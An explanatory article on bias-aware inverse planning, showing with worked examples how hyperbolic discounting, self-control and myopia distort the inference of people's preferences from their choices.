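# Inferring what people value from biased choices: inverse planning with models of human error

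## How choices reveal values, and why random error is the wrong model

Inverse planning is a method for inferring a person's values from their actions. It takes a model of how people turn values into actions and runs it in reverse. For example, an observer who sees someone walk past two cafés and into a third asks which values would have produced that walk, and concludes that the person probably prefers the third café. Machine-learning researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have studied closely related problems since the 1930s, and some psychologists think this is how people understand one another in ordinary life.

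A utility function, usually called a reward function in machine learning, gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. A planner, which includes the person's biases and limits, turns the utility function into a policy, the full description of what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only a sample of the policy, so inferring the person's values requires an assumption about the planner. The usual assumption is that people pick the best option apart from random slips. Bias-aware inverse planning replaces the random slips with models of particular human failings, such as giving in to temptation or looking only a few steps ahead.

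### From a choice back to a utility

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) begins with an example in which Alice orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. If hers was the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie. Her choice fits several utility functions, and an observer has to judge how likely each one is.

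Bayes' rule does the weighing:

P(utilities | choice) = P(choice | utilities) × P(utilities) / P(choice)

The left side is the probability of a utility function given the choice, which is what the observer wants to infer. P(utilities) is what the observer believed before seeing the choice, for instance that more people like cookies than eggplant. P(choice | utilities) is the probability that someone with those utilities would have chosen this way, which depends on the planner the observer assumes. P(choice) is that probability averaged over every utility function the observer considers possible.

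Jern and colleagues give an example small enough to compute by hand. A person can take one of three items, A, B or X, and takes X. Each item is worth either 1 or 2 to this person, and the observer initially gives each a 0.4 probability of being worth 2. Under the paper's decision rule, the person takes X about 46% of the time if it is worth 2 and about 25% of the time if it is worth 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X is worth 2 then rises from 0.40 to 0.56. If the person had instead chosen between two options that both contained X, the choice would not have changed that probability.

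The denominator matters because how much a choice reveals depends on the options the person turned down. If someone takes a bag of four sweets over a single sweet, we learn little about how much they like any one sweet in the bag, because nearly anyone would do the same. Someone who gives up the bag for the single sweet must like that sweet a lot.

### Noisy rationality

The 46% and the 25% come from a formula that most of this literature shares. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it in roughly this form:

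P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

Expected utility here includes the immediate outcome of the action and everything likely to follow from it, including the person's own later choices. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. This model is called noisy rationality, softmax rationality or Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the logit model.

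For two options, the formula reduces to odds of exp(α × the difference in utility) for choosing one over the other. If the difference is 1 unit, the person picks the better option 52% of the time at α = 0.1, 73% at α = 1, and 95% at α = 3. For a given α, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, which is plausible.

The noise is needed because without it, choosing the worse of two options would have probability zero, and a single slip would rule out the correct utility function for good. Jern and colleagues add that hidden factors affect every choice, so an observer has to allow for them somehow.

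Choices depend only on α multiplied by the utility difference, so doubling α and halving every utility leaves the behaviour unchanged. The observer has to fix α, or measure it some other way, before the units of utility mean anything.

For any α above zero, the person most often chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Noise can bring the choice frequencies closer together but can never reverse their order. Most of the argument below relies on this property.

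### Economics, machine learning and psychology

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, the economists' version of the idea, in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better or worse off. *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006) recounts that he also hoped to do without the concept of utility. But in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved revealed preference theory logically equivalent to the ordinary theory of utility, in which only the ranking of options matters.

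Revealed preference theory requires choices to be consistent. A shopper who takes bundle A when B is also affordable must never take B when A is affordable. A diner who orders the donut on Monday and the vegetarian meal on Tuesday, from the same menu at the same price, violates this condition. An economist who applies it strictly can conclude that no single fixed ranking explains the diner's choices, but little else. Probabilistic choice rules, which Jern and colleagues trace to Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974, let economists keep the ranking and treat the inconsistency as chance.

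In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for sequences of actions. They aimed to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, either to teach a machine a skill by example or to find out what a natural system is optimising. They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is awkward to work with because it includes functions that give every outcome the same reward, which make any behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell had already seen in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward function.

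Learning a person's reward function can be more useful than copying their behaviour, because preferences tend to last when circumstances change. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues describe utility as an "enduring cause" and the policy as its contingent effect. When a bridge closes, for example, someone's route to work changes, but their wish to arrive on time and avoid the motorway does not. A system can suggest a new route if it has learned that wish, but not if it has only memorised the old route. People also act on preferences they would struggle to put into numbers, such as what they want from a holiday.

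The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used the same mathematics in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to ask whether people infer goals in this way. They compared the problem to vision, which researchers sometimes call "inverse graphics" because the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning that many answers fit the data and only prior knowledge narrows them down.

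In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots, described as aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shorter way to goal B. When a dot went around the wall instead, participants soon rated B less likely, before the dot had headed towards any particular goal. They were reasoning about what the dot would have done if it had wanted B. The inverse-planning model made the same inference.

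Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. They open the paper with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. Their simplest model gives her one fixed goal plus noise, so it can explain the reversal only by assuming that her movements are very noisy. A model that leaves out what produced a behaviour has to treat that behaviour as noise. A richer model lets goals change along the way, and another allows for errands, such as posting a letter. The model with changing goals best fitted participants' ratings in the first experiment.

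Jern and colleagues tested the static version, using single choices instead of walks. They gave 85 undergraduates 47 choices, each made by a hypothetical person. For 43 students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. The model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the other 42, who judged tolerance of electric shocks, two versions of the model reached 0.90 and 0.93. A simpler model that left out how probable the choice was overall had a correlation of −0.51 for the sweets, which suggests that people use both halves of Bayes' rule. In a later experiment, participants did not expect the choosers to be perfect maximisers, which gives some support for including noise in a model of how observers think.

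These results concern how observers reason, and an observer may reason from a false theory. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum state that models of this family do not claim that people are rational, only that people's intuitive theory of other minds assumes it. That is enough for a psychologist, but an economist or engineer who wants to know what someone actually values needs an accurate model of how that person plans. A model's correlation of 0.98 with undergraduates' judgements does not show that it is accurate in this sense.

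### A diner who eats the donut seven times in ten

Suppose a person values the vegetarian meal more than the donut, but the donut is within reach at lunchtime and the person gives in to it 7 times in 10. An observer records the meals and assumes noisy rationality with α = 1.

The observer assumes that the odds of choosing the donut equal exp(α × the difference in utility). The odds are 0.7/0.3, so with α = 1 the observer concludes that the donut is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, units more to this person than the vegetarian meal. The size of this estimate depends on α, but its sign is also wrong, because the person actually values the vegetarian meal more.

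No positive value of α puts the vegetarian meal ahead, because under noisy rationality the option a person picks most often is always the one they value most. With α = 0.1, the donut's inferred value is 8.5 units higher than the meal's, and with α = 10 it is 0.085 units higher. Assuming that the diner is extremely erratic can explain a nearly even split, but not why they would consistently choose the less valued option more often.

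More data makes the observer's mistake worse. Suppose the observer starts by treating every frequency of donut-eating, from never to always, as equally likely. After ten meals, seven of them donuts, the observer puts the probability that the diner prefers the donut at about 89%. After a hundred meals in the same proportion, that probability exceeds 99.99%. Random errors would cancel out over a hundred meals, but temptation pushes the diner toward the donut at every one, so the observer grows more certain of something false.

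Evans and colleagues give a starker example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A noisily rational model correctly predicts that this person will smoke tomorrow. It would pass the test machine-learning researchers normally use, which is predicting held-out data, even though it has the person's values reversed.

The inferred values cause problems when someone acts on them. A shopping service built on this model would keep supplying the smoker with cigarettes. The model's predictions may also fail when the situation changes. If the smoker were offered a place at a clinic, or a pill that removes the craving, the model would predict a refusal, because it assumes the smoker already has what they want. Records of ordinary days would not reveal this error, because they contain no such offer.

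### The argument for modelling biases

The case for bias-aware inverse planning, as Evans and colleagues make it, comes down to three premises:

1. People's departures from their best choice are systematic, not random.
2. An observer who treats systematic departures as random noise will misread what people value.
3. Observers can model systematic departures and invert the model, and so recover the values.

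If all three hold, anyone who wants to learn values from behaviour should include biases in the planner, but each is open to dispute.

To support the claim that errors are systematic, Evans and colleagues cite behavioural economics, especially time inconsistency (abandoning a plan although nothing new has come to light) and framing effects (giving a different answer when a choice is worded differently). They add false beliefs, forgetting and limited powers of calculation. Few would deny that such patterns exist, but a critic can still ask whether a given pattern is an error. Perhaps the diner likes donuts, or likes variety, and only feels obliged to speak well of vegetables. Calling the donut an error requires a prior judgment about which choice was best, and the record of meals does not contain that judgment.

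The noise assumption does more harm when the bias is stronger. Suppose that a diner values a vegetarian meal by 2 units more than a donut, and that temptation adds 1.15 units to the donut at the moment of choice. With α = 1, this diner eats the donut 3 times in 10, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the vegetarian meal is ahead by 0.85. That is less than half the true gap, but the order is right, which is enough for deciding which lunch to recommend. Biases that push in different directions on different days may also behave almost like noise. Someone who holds that preferring something just means choosing it could object more radically that the observer did not misread the diner at all, and that a smoker's regret is not evidence of a different preference.

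The third premise has drawn the most technical criticism. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that every such inference needs a behavioural model linking preferences to actions, and that the real link is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. A model that accounts for biases will also be wrong, though in different ways. Evans and colleagues concede that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences when false beliefs and biases are possible.

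Suppose the planner in the diner example adds a temptation bonus to the donut. With α = 1, a diner who values the vegetarian meal by 1 unit more than the donut, but feels a temptation bonus of 1.85, eats the donut 7 times in 10. So does a diner who values the donut by 0.85 more and feels no temptation. An observer who sees only their lunches can't tell the two apart, however long the record. An impossibility theorem extends this problem to behaviour in general.

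Watching the diner in a second situation might help. Suppose the donut is tempting only when it is within reach, and both people have to order the day before. The first will then order the vegetarian meal 73% of the time, and the second will still order the donut 70% of the time. Economists' models of time inconsistency, such as hyperbolic discounting, use such contrasts. Cao and colleagues prove something similar for noisily rational agents: behaviour under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. But their proof assumes the planner is known. The advance-order test also assumes that the order placed the day before expresses what the diner values and the lunch eaten on the day does not. A critic could argue the opposite, that the diner orders the vegetarian meal in advance to look good and reveals their real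 preference at lunch.

Evans and colleagues infer a probability for each combination of values, beliefs and biases that could explain the actions. An observer who cannot tell the tempted diner from the donut lover therefore still knows that both are possible. Assuming noisy rationality would rule out the tempted diner before the observer had seen any lunches.

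## A diner who plans a healthy lunch and ends up at the donut shop

The last example added a temptation bonus to the donut. That describes the diner's lapses but doesn't explain why someone would order the vegetarian meal a day ahead and still want the donut at noon. Evans and colleagues derive both choices from a single utility function by modelling how people discount delayed outcomes. They then use a person's path through a small grid of restaurants to infer what the person likes, how steeply the person discounts, and whether the person foresees their own lapses.

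### How a preference reverses on the way to lunch

Under hyperbolic discounting, a person weights an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1, an outcome one step away counts half as much as the same outcome now, while an outcome 31 steps away counts 97% as much as one 30 steps away. In an example from Evans and colleagues, such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. People who can only imagine the future noisily may behave as if they discounted hyperbolically, even if they aren't impatient.

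Each restaurant in the model gives utility twice, on arrival and one step later, so a meal can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose the donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the vegetarian cafe gives −10 and then 20. Without discounting, the donut totals 0 and the cafe totals 10. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as what the person values, though that is disputable.

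Now put a walker with k = 1 on a street where the donut shop is 4 steps away and the cafe is 6. The donut is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33 to this walker, and the cafe −10/7 + 20/8 = 1.07, so the walker sets off for the cafe. The values then change along the way:

| Steps to the donut shop | Steps to the cafe | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
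| 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

One step from the donut shop, the walker would rather go in, although they have learned nothing new about either restaurant.

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. It multiplies an outcome's weight by a constant for each step of delay, and if that constant is 0.8, the cafe is worth 1.92 times as much as the donut at every point along the street.

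### Naive and sophisticated walkers

The discount curve alone doesn't settle where the walker eats, because a plan also depends on what the walker expects to do later. Evans and colleagues extend the noisy-rationality formula with a delay d:

P(a in state s at delay d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a, s, d))

EU(a, s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(a′, s′, d + 1)

In these formulas, s is the walker's current situation, a is an action, and U(s, a) is the immediate utility of taking that action in that situation. The next situation is s′, and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there. The average is over the possible next situations and the walker's possible actions in them. When the walker actually acts, d is 0.

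The two types of walker differ only in how they predict a′:

- A naive walker predicts a′ using delay d + 1.
- A sophisticated walker predicts a′ using delay 0.

The naive walker assumes that their future self will keep measuring delays from today and so will agree with today's plan. They take the shortest route to the cafe, expecting to walk past the donut shop, but go in for a donut when they are one step from its door.

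The sophisticated walker resets the delay to 0 when predicting each later choice, because that choice will be immediate when they make it. They still discount its consequences from the present. They therefore see that the short route, which would be worth 1.07 if it ended with lunch at the cafe, ends in a donut worth 0.33. If an 8-step detour reaches the cafe without passing the donut shop, they take it because it is worth 0.89.

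Suppose the donut shop has a second branch, 3 steps from the start in another direction, with a donut worth 0.50. The sophisticated walker would still choose to reach the cafe by a detour of up to 16 steps. If no detour exists, they would go straight to the nearer donut. If the cafe's later payoff were 25 instead of 20, the cafe would be worth 2.50 at the moment of temptation, compared with 1.67 for the donut. The sophisticated walker would then correctly predict that they could resist the donut, and would take the short route.

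In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) describe a person as a series of selves, one for each period, each of which makes one decision and hands control to the next. A naive self expects later selves to share its priorities, while a sophisticated self knows they won't and plans accordingly. The paper cites extensive evidence that people reason both ways, depending on the context, so an observer can't know in advance whether the diner is naive or sophisticated.

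### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues treat five things about the walker as unknown: utilities, beliefs about the world (such as which restaurants are open), type, the discount parameter k, and the noise parameter α. The type can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. The model scores each combination of values by multiplying the probabilities of the walker's steps, then applies Bayes' rule.

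Evans and colleagues start by assuming that all values within a fixed range are equally likely, before observing any steps. They divide each range into a grid and compute the answer exactly, by enumeration. They wrote the agents in WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models, where a complete discounting agent takes about twenty lines. To try a different bias, a researcher rewrites part of the agent and leaves the inference unchanged.

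Suppose an observer sees the naive walker's route, which heads towards the cafe and then turns off to the farther donut shop. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who simply wanted the cafe would have kept going. Under the model, the walker must therefore be either extremely noisy or naive.

If the walker is naive, an observer can infer from the lapse that they prefer the cafe, and roughly by how much. In the example above, with the other payoffs held fixed, a noise-free naive walker takes this route only if the cafe's later payoff is between about 15.4 and 20.8. If it were lower, they would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, they would have resisted the farther one.

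The detour to the cafe has more possible explanations. A sophisticated walker might take it to avoid the donut shop. But if the detour passes a noodle shop that is closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. In the model, what the detour implies about the walker's preferences depends on what they believed. If they firmly believed the noodle shop was open, the detour is evidence that they strongly like noodles, but if they knew it was closed, the detour is no evidence either way. The detour also makes most sense when the walker's discounting and their liking for the cafe are in balance, because someone who liked the cafe very much and discounted little could have walked past the donut shop without giving in.

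The bias-aware and noise-only models differ most clearly when the observer sees the same person on three occasions. The person eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, after taking the detour. Under the noise-only model, which leaves out time inconsistency, the observer infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The bias-aware model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the observer initially considers high noise less likely.

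### A worker who waits until the deadline

In the smoker example, the noise-only model predicted behaviour well but got the smoker's values backwards. Sometimes it also gets the predictions wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan work through such a case in their online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*.

A person has ten days to do an unpleasant task. The work has a utility of −1, and the reward arrives a day later and shrinks by 0.1 for each day the person waits. A person who doesn't discount and finds the task worth doing would do it at once. A naive person with k = 2 and an initial reward of 4 values working today at −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so they wait. They keep waiting for the same reason until the last opportunity. By then the reward has fallen to 3.2, but working is still worth 0.07 and waiting is worth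 nothing, so they do the task.

We can interpret the person's waiting with two models, one that allows only for noise and one that also allows for naive discounting. With two days left, the noise-only model implies that the person almost certainly doesn't care about the task, and it gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it at the last minute. The other model gives about 0.2. This probability isn't higher because the person may really not care, or may discount too steeply to do the work even at the last minute.

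When the person does the work, the noise-only model can explain it only if the reward was large all along and the person is extremely erratic. In the other model, the estimated reward rises and the estimated noise barely changes. Anyone who has met a deadline at the last minute will probably find the second explanation more convincing. The data can also favour it here, because the two models made different predictions.

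### Fifty people judge three lunches

Evans and colleagues tested their model by comparing its conclusions with those of human observers, who saw the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people judged either the naive walk or the sophisticated one. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, which came from a pilot study in which other people had described the walks in their own words. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one, above a wish for variety, a liking for donuts or a liking for long walks. But they had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe, and the list they rated included temptation.

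In the second experiment, observers were no longer shown earlier walks or told that the walker's beliefs were accurate, and they wrote their own explanations. Of the 71 participants, 31 saw the naive walk and 40 saw the sophisticated one. Temptation was no longer the favourite explanation. People more often said that the walker held a false belief or liked one donut shop better than the other. One participant wrote of the naive walker, "He did not know there was a closer location."

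The model also ranked temptation below these explanations. It scores an explanation by how probable the walk is on average across all the utilities that the explanation allows. Temptation explains the naive walk only if the cafe's utility is in a narrow range, so its average is low. A preference for the farther donut shop works for a much wider range of utilities. It is somewhat reassuring that the model ranked simpler explanations higher when given a single walk and no background, since a model that includes biases might attribute every odd action to one.

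In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches described above and said which restaurant the diner preferred. Although the diner had chosen donuts twice, 54% of participants said the diner preferred the cafe, which is close to the model's 0.59.

That is a thin majority, and the paper's margin of 7 percentage points either way already includes an even split. If 50 people answered once each, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The comparison also mixes two kinds of number, since 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is one observer's degree of confidence. If fifty observers all thought the cafe was 59% likely to be the favourite, and each had to name the likelier favourite, all fifty would name the cafe.

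The result still fits poorly with the idea that everyone simply counts choices, because then nearly everyone would have said donuts. Evans and colleagues write that they found little support for inferring that people most value what they choose most often, but 46% did say donuts, which suggests that people were divided.

A larger sample would narrow the margin, but the walker is a drawing on a grid, so it has no values to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for later work: more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement. Progress on more realistic settings has been slow. A decade later, *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) applied similar methods to memory decay and recovered the correct limits from fewer than 100 observed steps, but it still used simulated agents in a navigation task.

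Real diners may also change more than the model allows, since it gives each person one k and one type for all their lunches. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found systematic variation within the same person. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) model naivety as a matter of degree. In their model, a person can be overoptimistic about both their impatience and their self-control, and can become less so over time. A diner who has repeatedly regretted eating donuts may start taking the detour. An observer who assumes a fixed type would see this as noise or a change in tastes.

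### What unlimited observation would leave open

Even an observer who knows k, the noise level and the person's type, and who can watch forever, may still be unable to tell what the person would do without the inconsistency. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which beats going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate add a resolute type, who sticks to whichever plan looked best at the start, and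 so buys and exercises. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never creates such a conflict, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955, and under it the three types act identically.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly what a naive or sophisticated person's behaviour leaves undetermined about their utility function in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. Noisily rational choices depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a given situation doesn't change the person's behaviour. Whatever amount is added in each situation, some utility function produces the resulting values.

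In the gym example, people with different preferences can make the same choices. Another naive person, also with k = 1, might enjoy buying a membership (1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get nothing from it afterwards (0). For both this person and the original one, buying is worth 1 more than going home at the start, and exercising is worth 1 less than going home after the purchase. They therefore behave identically at every noise level, and an observer could never tell them apart from these choices. Yet the original person would gain 13 units in total by going through with the exercise, while the second does best by buying the membership and going home.

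When a person discounts exponentially, the corresponding ambiguity doesn't affect which plan is best, because the same plan is best under every utility function that fits their behaviour. Under hyperbolic discounting, an observer can still predict the person's behaviour in that setting but can't always tell which plan would be best for a time-consistent version of them, which a helper needs to know to counteract the bias.

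Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in any setting that ends after a limited number of steps and in which some choice affects where the person goes next, if the person and the consistent planner give different relative weights to an outcome one step away. Every utility function then has at least one rival that fits the person's behaviour equally well but implies different behaviour for the consistent planner.

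The theorem proves that a rival explanation exists but doesn't show how plausible it is. An observer who knows that most gym members want to be fit can give the second person's utilities a low prior probability, though some gym members may really be like that person. Evans and colleagues' model uses uniform priors, which don't include this information.

A second setting can help here, as it did with the advance lunch order, because each theorem concerns a single environment. Suppose both people could book a session for tomorrow with no way to cancel. The first would accept, because the session is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 today, and the second would refuse, because it is worth −0.5. But the observer has to know k to calculate these values. Skalse and Abate leave open how large an observer's error is when they assume the wrong discount function, and which of their types best fits people.

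### Two systems instead of a self for every moment

Hyperbolic discounting also makes a helper decide whose wishes count when the morning self wants the cafe and the noon self wants a donut. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) avoids a succession of selves by using a popular model from psychology, in which two systems are present at every moment, each with its own utility function. The fast, automatic system 1 proposes an action, and the slower, deliberate system 2 can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so.

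The basic example is again a snack. For system 1, a donut is worth 1 and a kale smoothie 0. For system 2, which includes the person's wish to keep to a diet, the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1. The person picks the action a with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(a))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' utilities and ψ sets how costly self-control is. The donut needs no self-control, so its value is −1. The kale has a value of 1 − ψ. The person chooses kale if ψ is 2 or less.

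The preference reverses because system 1 discounts delayed outcomes more steeply than system 2. The two systems weight an outcome one step away by γ₁ and γ₂ respectively, so a person choosing tomorrow's lunch today picks kale whenever ψ ≤ 2γ₂/γ₁. With Peysakhovich's values of 0.6 and 0.99, that limit is 3.3. Anyone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today but commits to kale for tomorrow.

The model also explains why people pay to restrict their own options, for instance by hiring a trainer to get them out of bed at 6 a.m. A rational person wouldn't need a trainer to get up.

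In this model, an intervention helps if it increases system 2's utility, and Peysakhovich considers this lack of ambiguity an advantage. But the criterion works only if system 2's utility is the person's true utility, which the model assumes. Someone who thinks the pleasure of a donut counts for something would have to reject that assumption. The two-system model therefore still requires a decision about whose preferences to respect, similar to the one the hyperbolic model requires.

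To test inference with this model, Peysakhovich simulated people on a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie, with ψ = 5. One advantage over the cafe experiments is that the researcher knows the true utilities. He simulated two versions of a person, which calculate the cost of self-control differently. The naive version assumes that system 1 will make every choice from the next step onwards, while the sophisticated version uses what the person will actually do. Starting from the corner of the grid, both versions reach the kale by going around the donut. The naive version stays very far from the donut, because every step past a reachable donut counts as a sacrifice. The sophisticated version passes one step away from it.

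Peysakhovich then gave three inference methods 50 walks from every starting point, along with the true discount rates. The method that assumed rational planning inferred that both versions of the person liked donuts. With ψ = 5, an immediate donut has a value of −1 and immediate kale has a value of −4, so anyone who starts near the donut eats it, and a rational planner would do so only if they wanted it. An assistant using this inference would offer the person a donut rather than nothing, although system 2 prefers nothing. The method that used the correct two-system model attributed the liking for donuts to system 1 alone.

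This task is much easier if the observer already knows the discount rates than if they must estimate them from the same walks. In an immediate choice, behaviour depends only on the sum r₂ + ψr₁, so an observer can't tell from it how much of the donut's appeal comes from each system. Choices about more distant snacks can separate the two, because system 1's share shrinks faster with delay.

The two-system models also performed differently when applied to the wrong kind of person. The sophisticated model still put the preferences in the right order when the walks came from naive people. But the naive model got the preferences wrong when the walks came from sophisticated people, as had the rational model, which ignores self-control altogether. Peysakhovich thinks the naive model is the more plausible account of real people, but leaves the question to experiment.

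## People who look only a few steps ahead or imagine only a few outcomes

A diner may also eat the donut because they haven't thought ahead to the afternoon. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the online textbook, separates biases such as time inconsistency, which a computer could easily avoid, from cognitive bounds, which affect anyone or anything with limited time and memory. The book doesn't present this as a firm scientific distinction, since some biases may be shortcuts people use to cope with their limits.

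Planning further ahead quickly becomes too much work for anyone. A person with three options at each step has 9 possible sequences over two steps, 59,049 over ten and about 3.5 billion over twenty. A computer can save work by storing results it needs more than once. That helps less when the person is unsure about the world, because they then have to plan for everything they might learn along the way.

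Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, modelled people who hold false beliefs or abandon their plans. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a workshop paper from autumn 2015 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, covers people with limited ability to plan. One such limit is myopia, which means ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps when planning. Another is sampling error, which arises when a person judges an option by imagining a few possible outcomes that happen to be unrepresentative.

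### A cut-off on the future

The textbook calls a person reward-myopic if they choose each action as though everything would end C steps from now. For the donut walker, an outcome at delay d had the weight 1/(1 + kd). A myopic person uses a cut-off instead:

weight at delay d = 1 if d < C, and 0 otherwise

After each step, the person plans again and can see one step further ahead. Like the naive walker, they mispredict their own later choices, because they will later consider outcomes that they now ignore. Unlike discounting, myopia saves effort, since the person doesn't have to think about anything beyond the cut-off.

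Myopic planning works badly when a reward comes after many unpleasant steps. The textbook's example is climbing a mountain, which gets more exhausting up to the summit. Suppose three stages of a climb have utilities of −1, −2 and −3, and the view at the end is worth 20. The whole trip is worth 14, and someone with C = 4 counts all four utilities and makes the climb. Someone with C = 3 counts only the three unpleasant stages and stays at home. An observer who assumes full planning and little noise would conclude that the view is worth less than 6 to this person, even though they would have stayed at home if it had been worth 1,000.

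### Choosing chocolate every time

A short horizon also discourages people from trying new things. In the textbook's example, a person chooses repeatedly between two machines. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The person thinks there is a 30% chance of champagne, which is worth 20 to them, while getting nothing is worth 0. An observer knows all this and wants to infer c, the value of the chocolate. The person starts by choosing chocolate.

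If the person has N choices in total, always taking chocolate is worth N × c. Trying the other machine first is worth

0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × (N − 1)c

because a person who gets nothing on the first try goes back to chocolate. Chocolate is therefore the better first choice only if c is above 60N/(3N + 7). That threshold is 9.2 for two choices and 16.2 for ten, since finding out about the champagne pays off more when there is more time to enjoy it.

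The observer in the textbook starts by treating every whole number from 0 to 19, and also 25, as equally likely values of c, which gives an average of 10.2. If the observer assumes full planning, seeing the person choose chocolate raises the estimate to 15.5 with two choices and 19.8 with ten. But a person with C = 1 compares only one chocolate with a 30% chance of one champagne, which is worth 6, so they would choose chocolate at c = 7 however many choices they had left.

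If the observer instead gives a 40% probability to C = 1 and spreads the rest over values from 2 to 10, as the textbook does, the same arithmetic gives an estimate of c of 14.6 for two choices and 15.0 for ten. The observer treats the long lack of exploration mainly as evidence of myopia, so the probability of C = 1 rises from 47% to 54%.

The textbook compares this decision to choosing restaurants or media channels, where people know some options well and others hardly at all. Someone who orders the same dish on every visit might love it, or might never think beyond tonight's dinner. They might also expect the other dishes to be bad, but the example rules this out because the observer knows what the person believes. A free taste of another dish would help distinguish these explanations, because the person could learn about it without planning an experiment.

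Myopia doesn't always reduce a person's reward much. In one of the textbook's simulations, a person with a cut-off of C = 1 chose between two machines 100 times, and their average reward came close to what someone who knew the better machine would expect. This happened because their choices were noisy, so they sometimes tried the other machine by accident. With the same cut-off and no noise, they would never have explored. An observer who treats the noise purely as error would miss that it helped this person.

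### People who don't expect to learn

The textbook also describes an update-myopic person, who counts all future rewards but assumes that they will stop learning after C steps. In the formal model, the cut-off changes how the person expects to revise their beliefs:

b′(s′) ∝ I × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b(s) is the person's current probability that they are in situation s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over every situation the person might be in now. Before the cut-off, I is the probability of what the person would observe in s′, which gives the usual Bayesian update. After the cut-off, I is 1, so the person imagines that their later self will learn nothing from what they observe.

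For example, someone looking for dinner in a foreign city without a phone can judge a restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. They know that restaurant A has a quality of 3 and that, of two other restaurants a few blocks away, one has a quality of 5 and the other 0, but they don't know which is which. With full planning, they would walk over, check both and eat at the better one. If their cut-off is shorter than the walk, they expect to have to guess when they get there, so the trip seems worth 2.5 and they eat at A.

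An observer who assumes full planning would wrongly infer that A is worth nearly 5 to this person, or that they hate walking. A navigation app that made the second mistake might keep sending them on short, dull routes.

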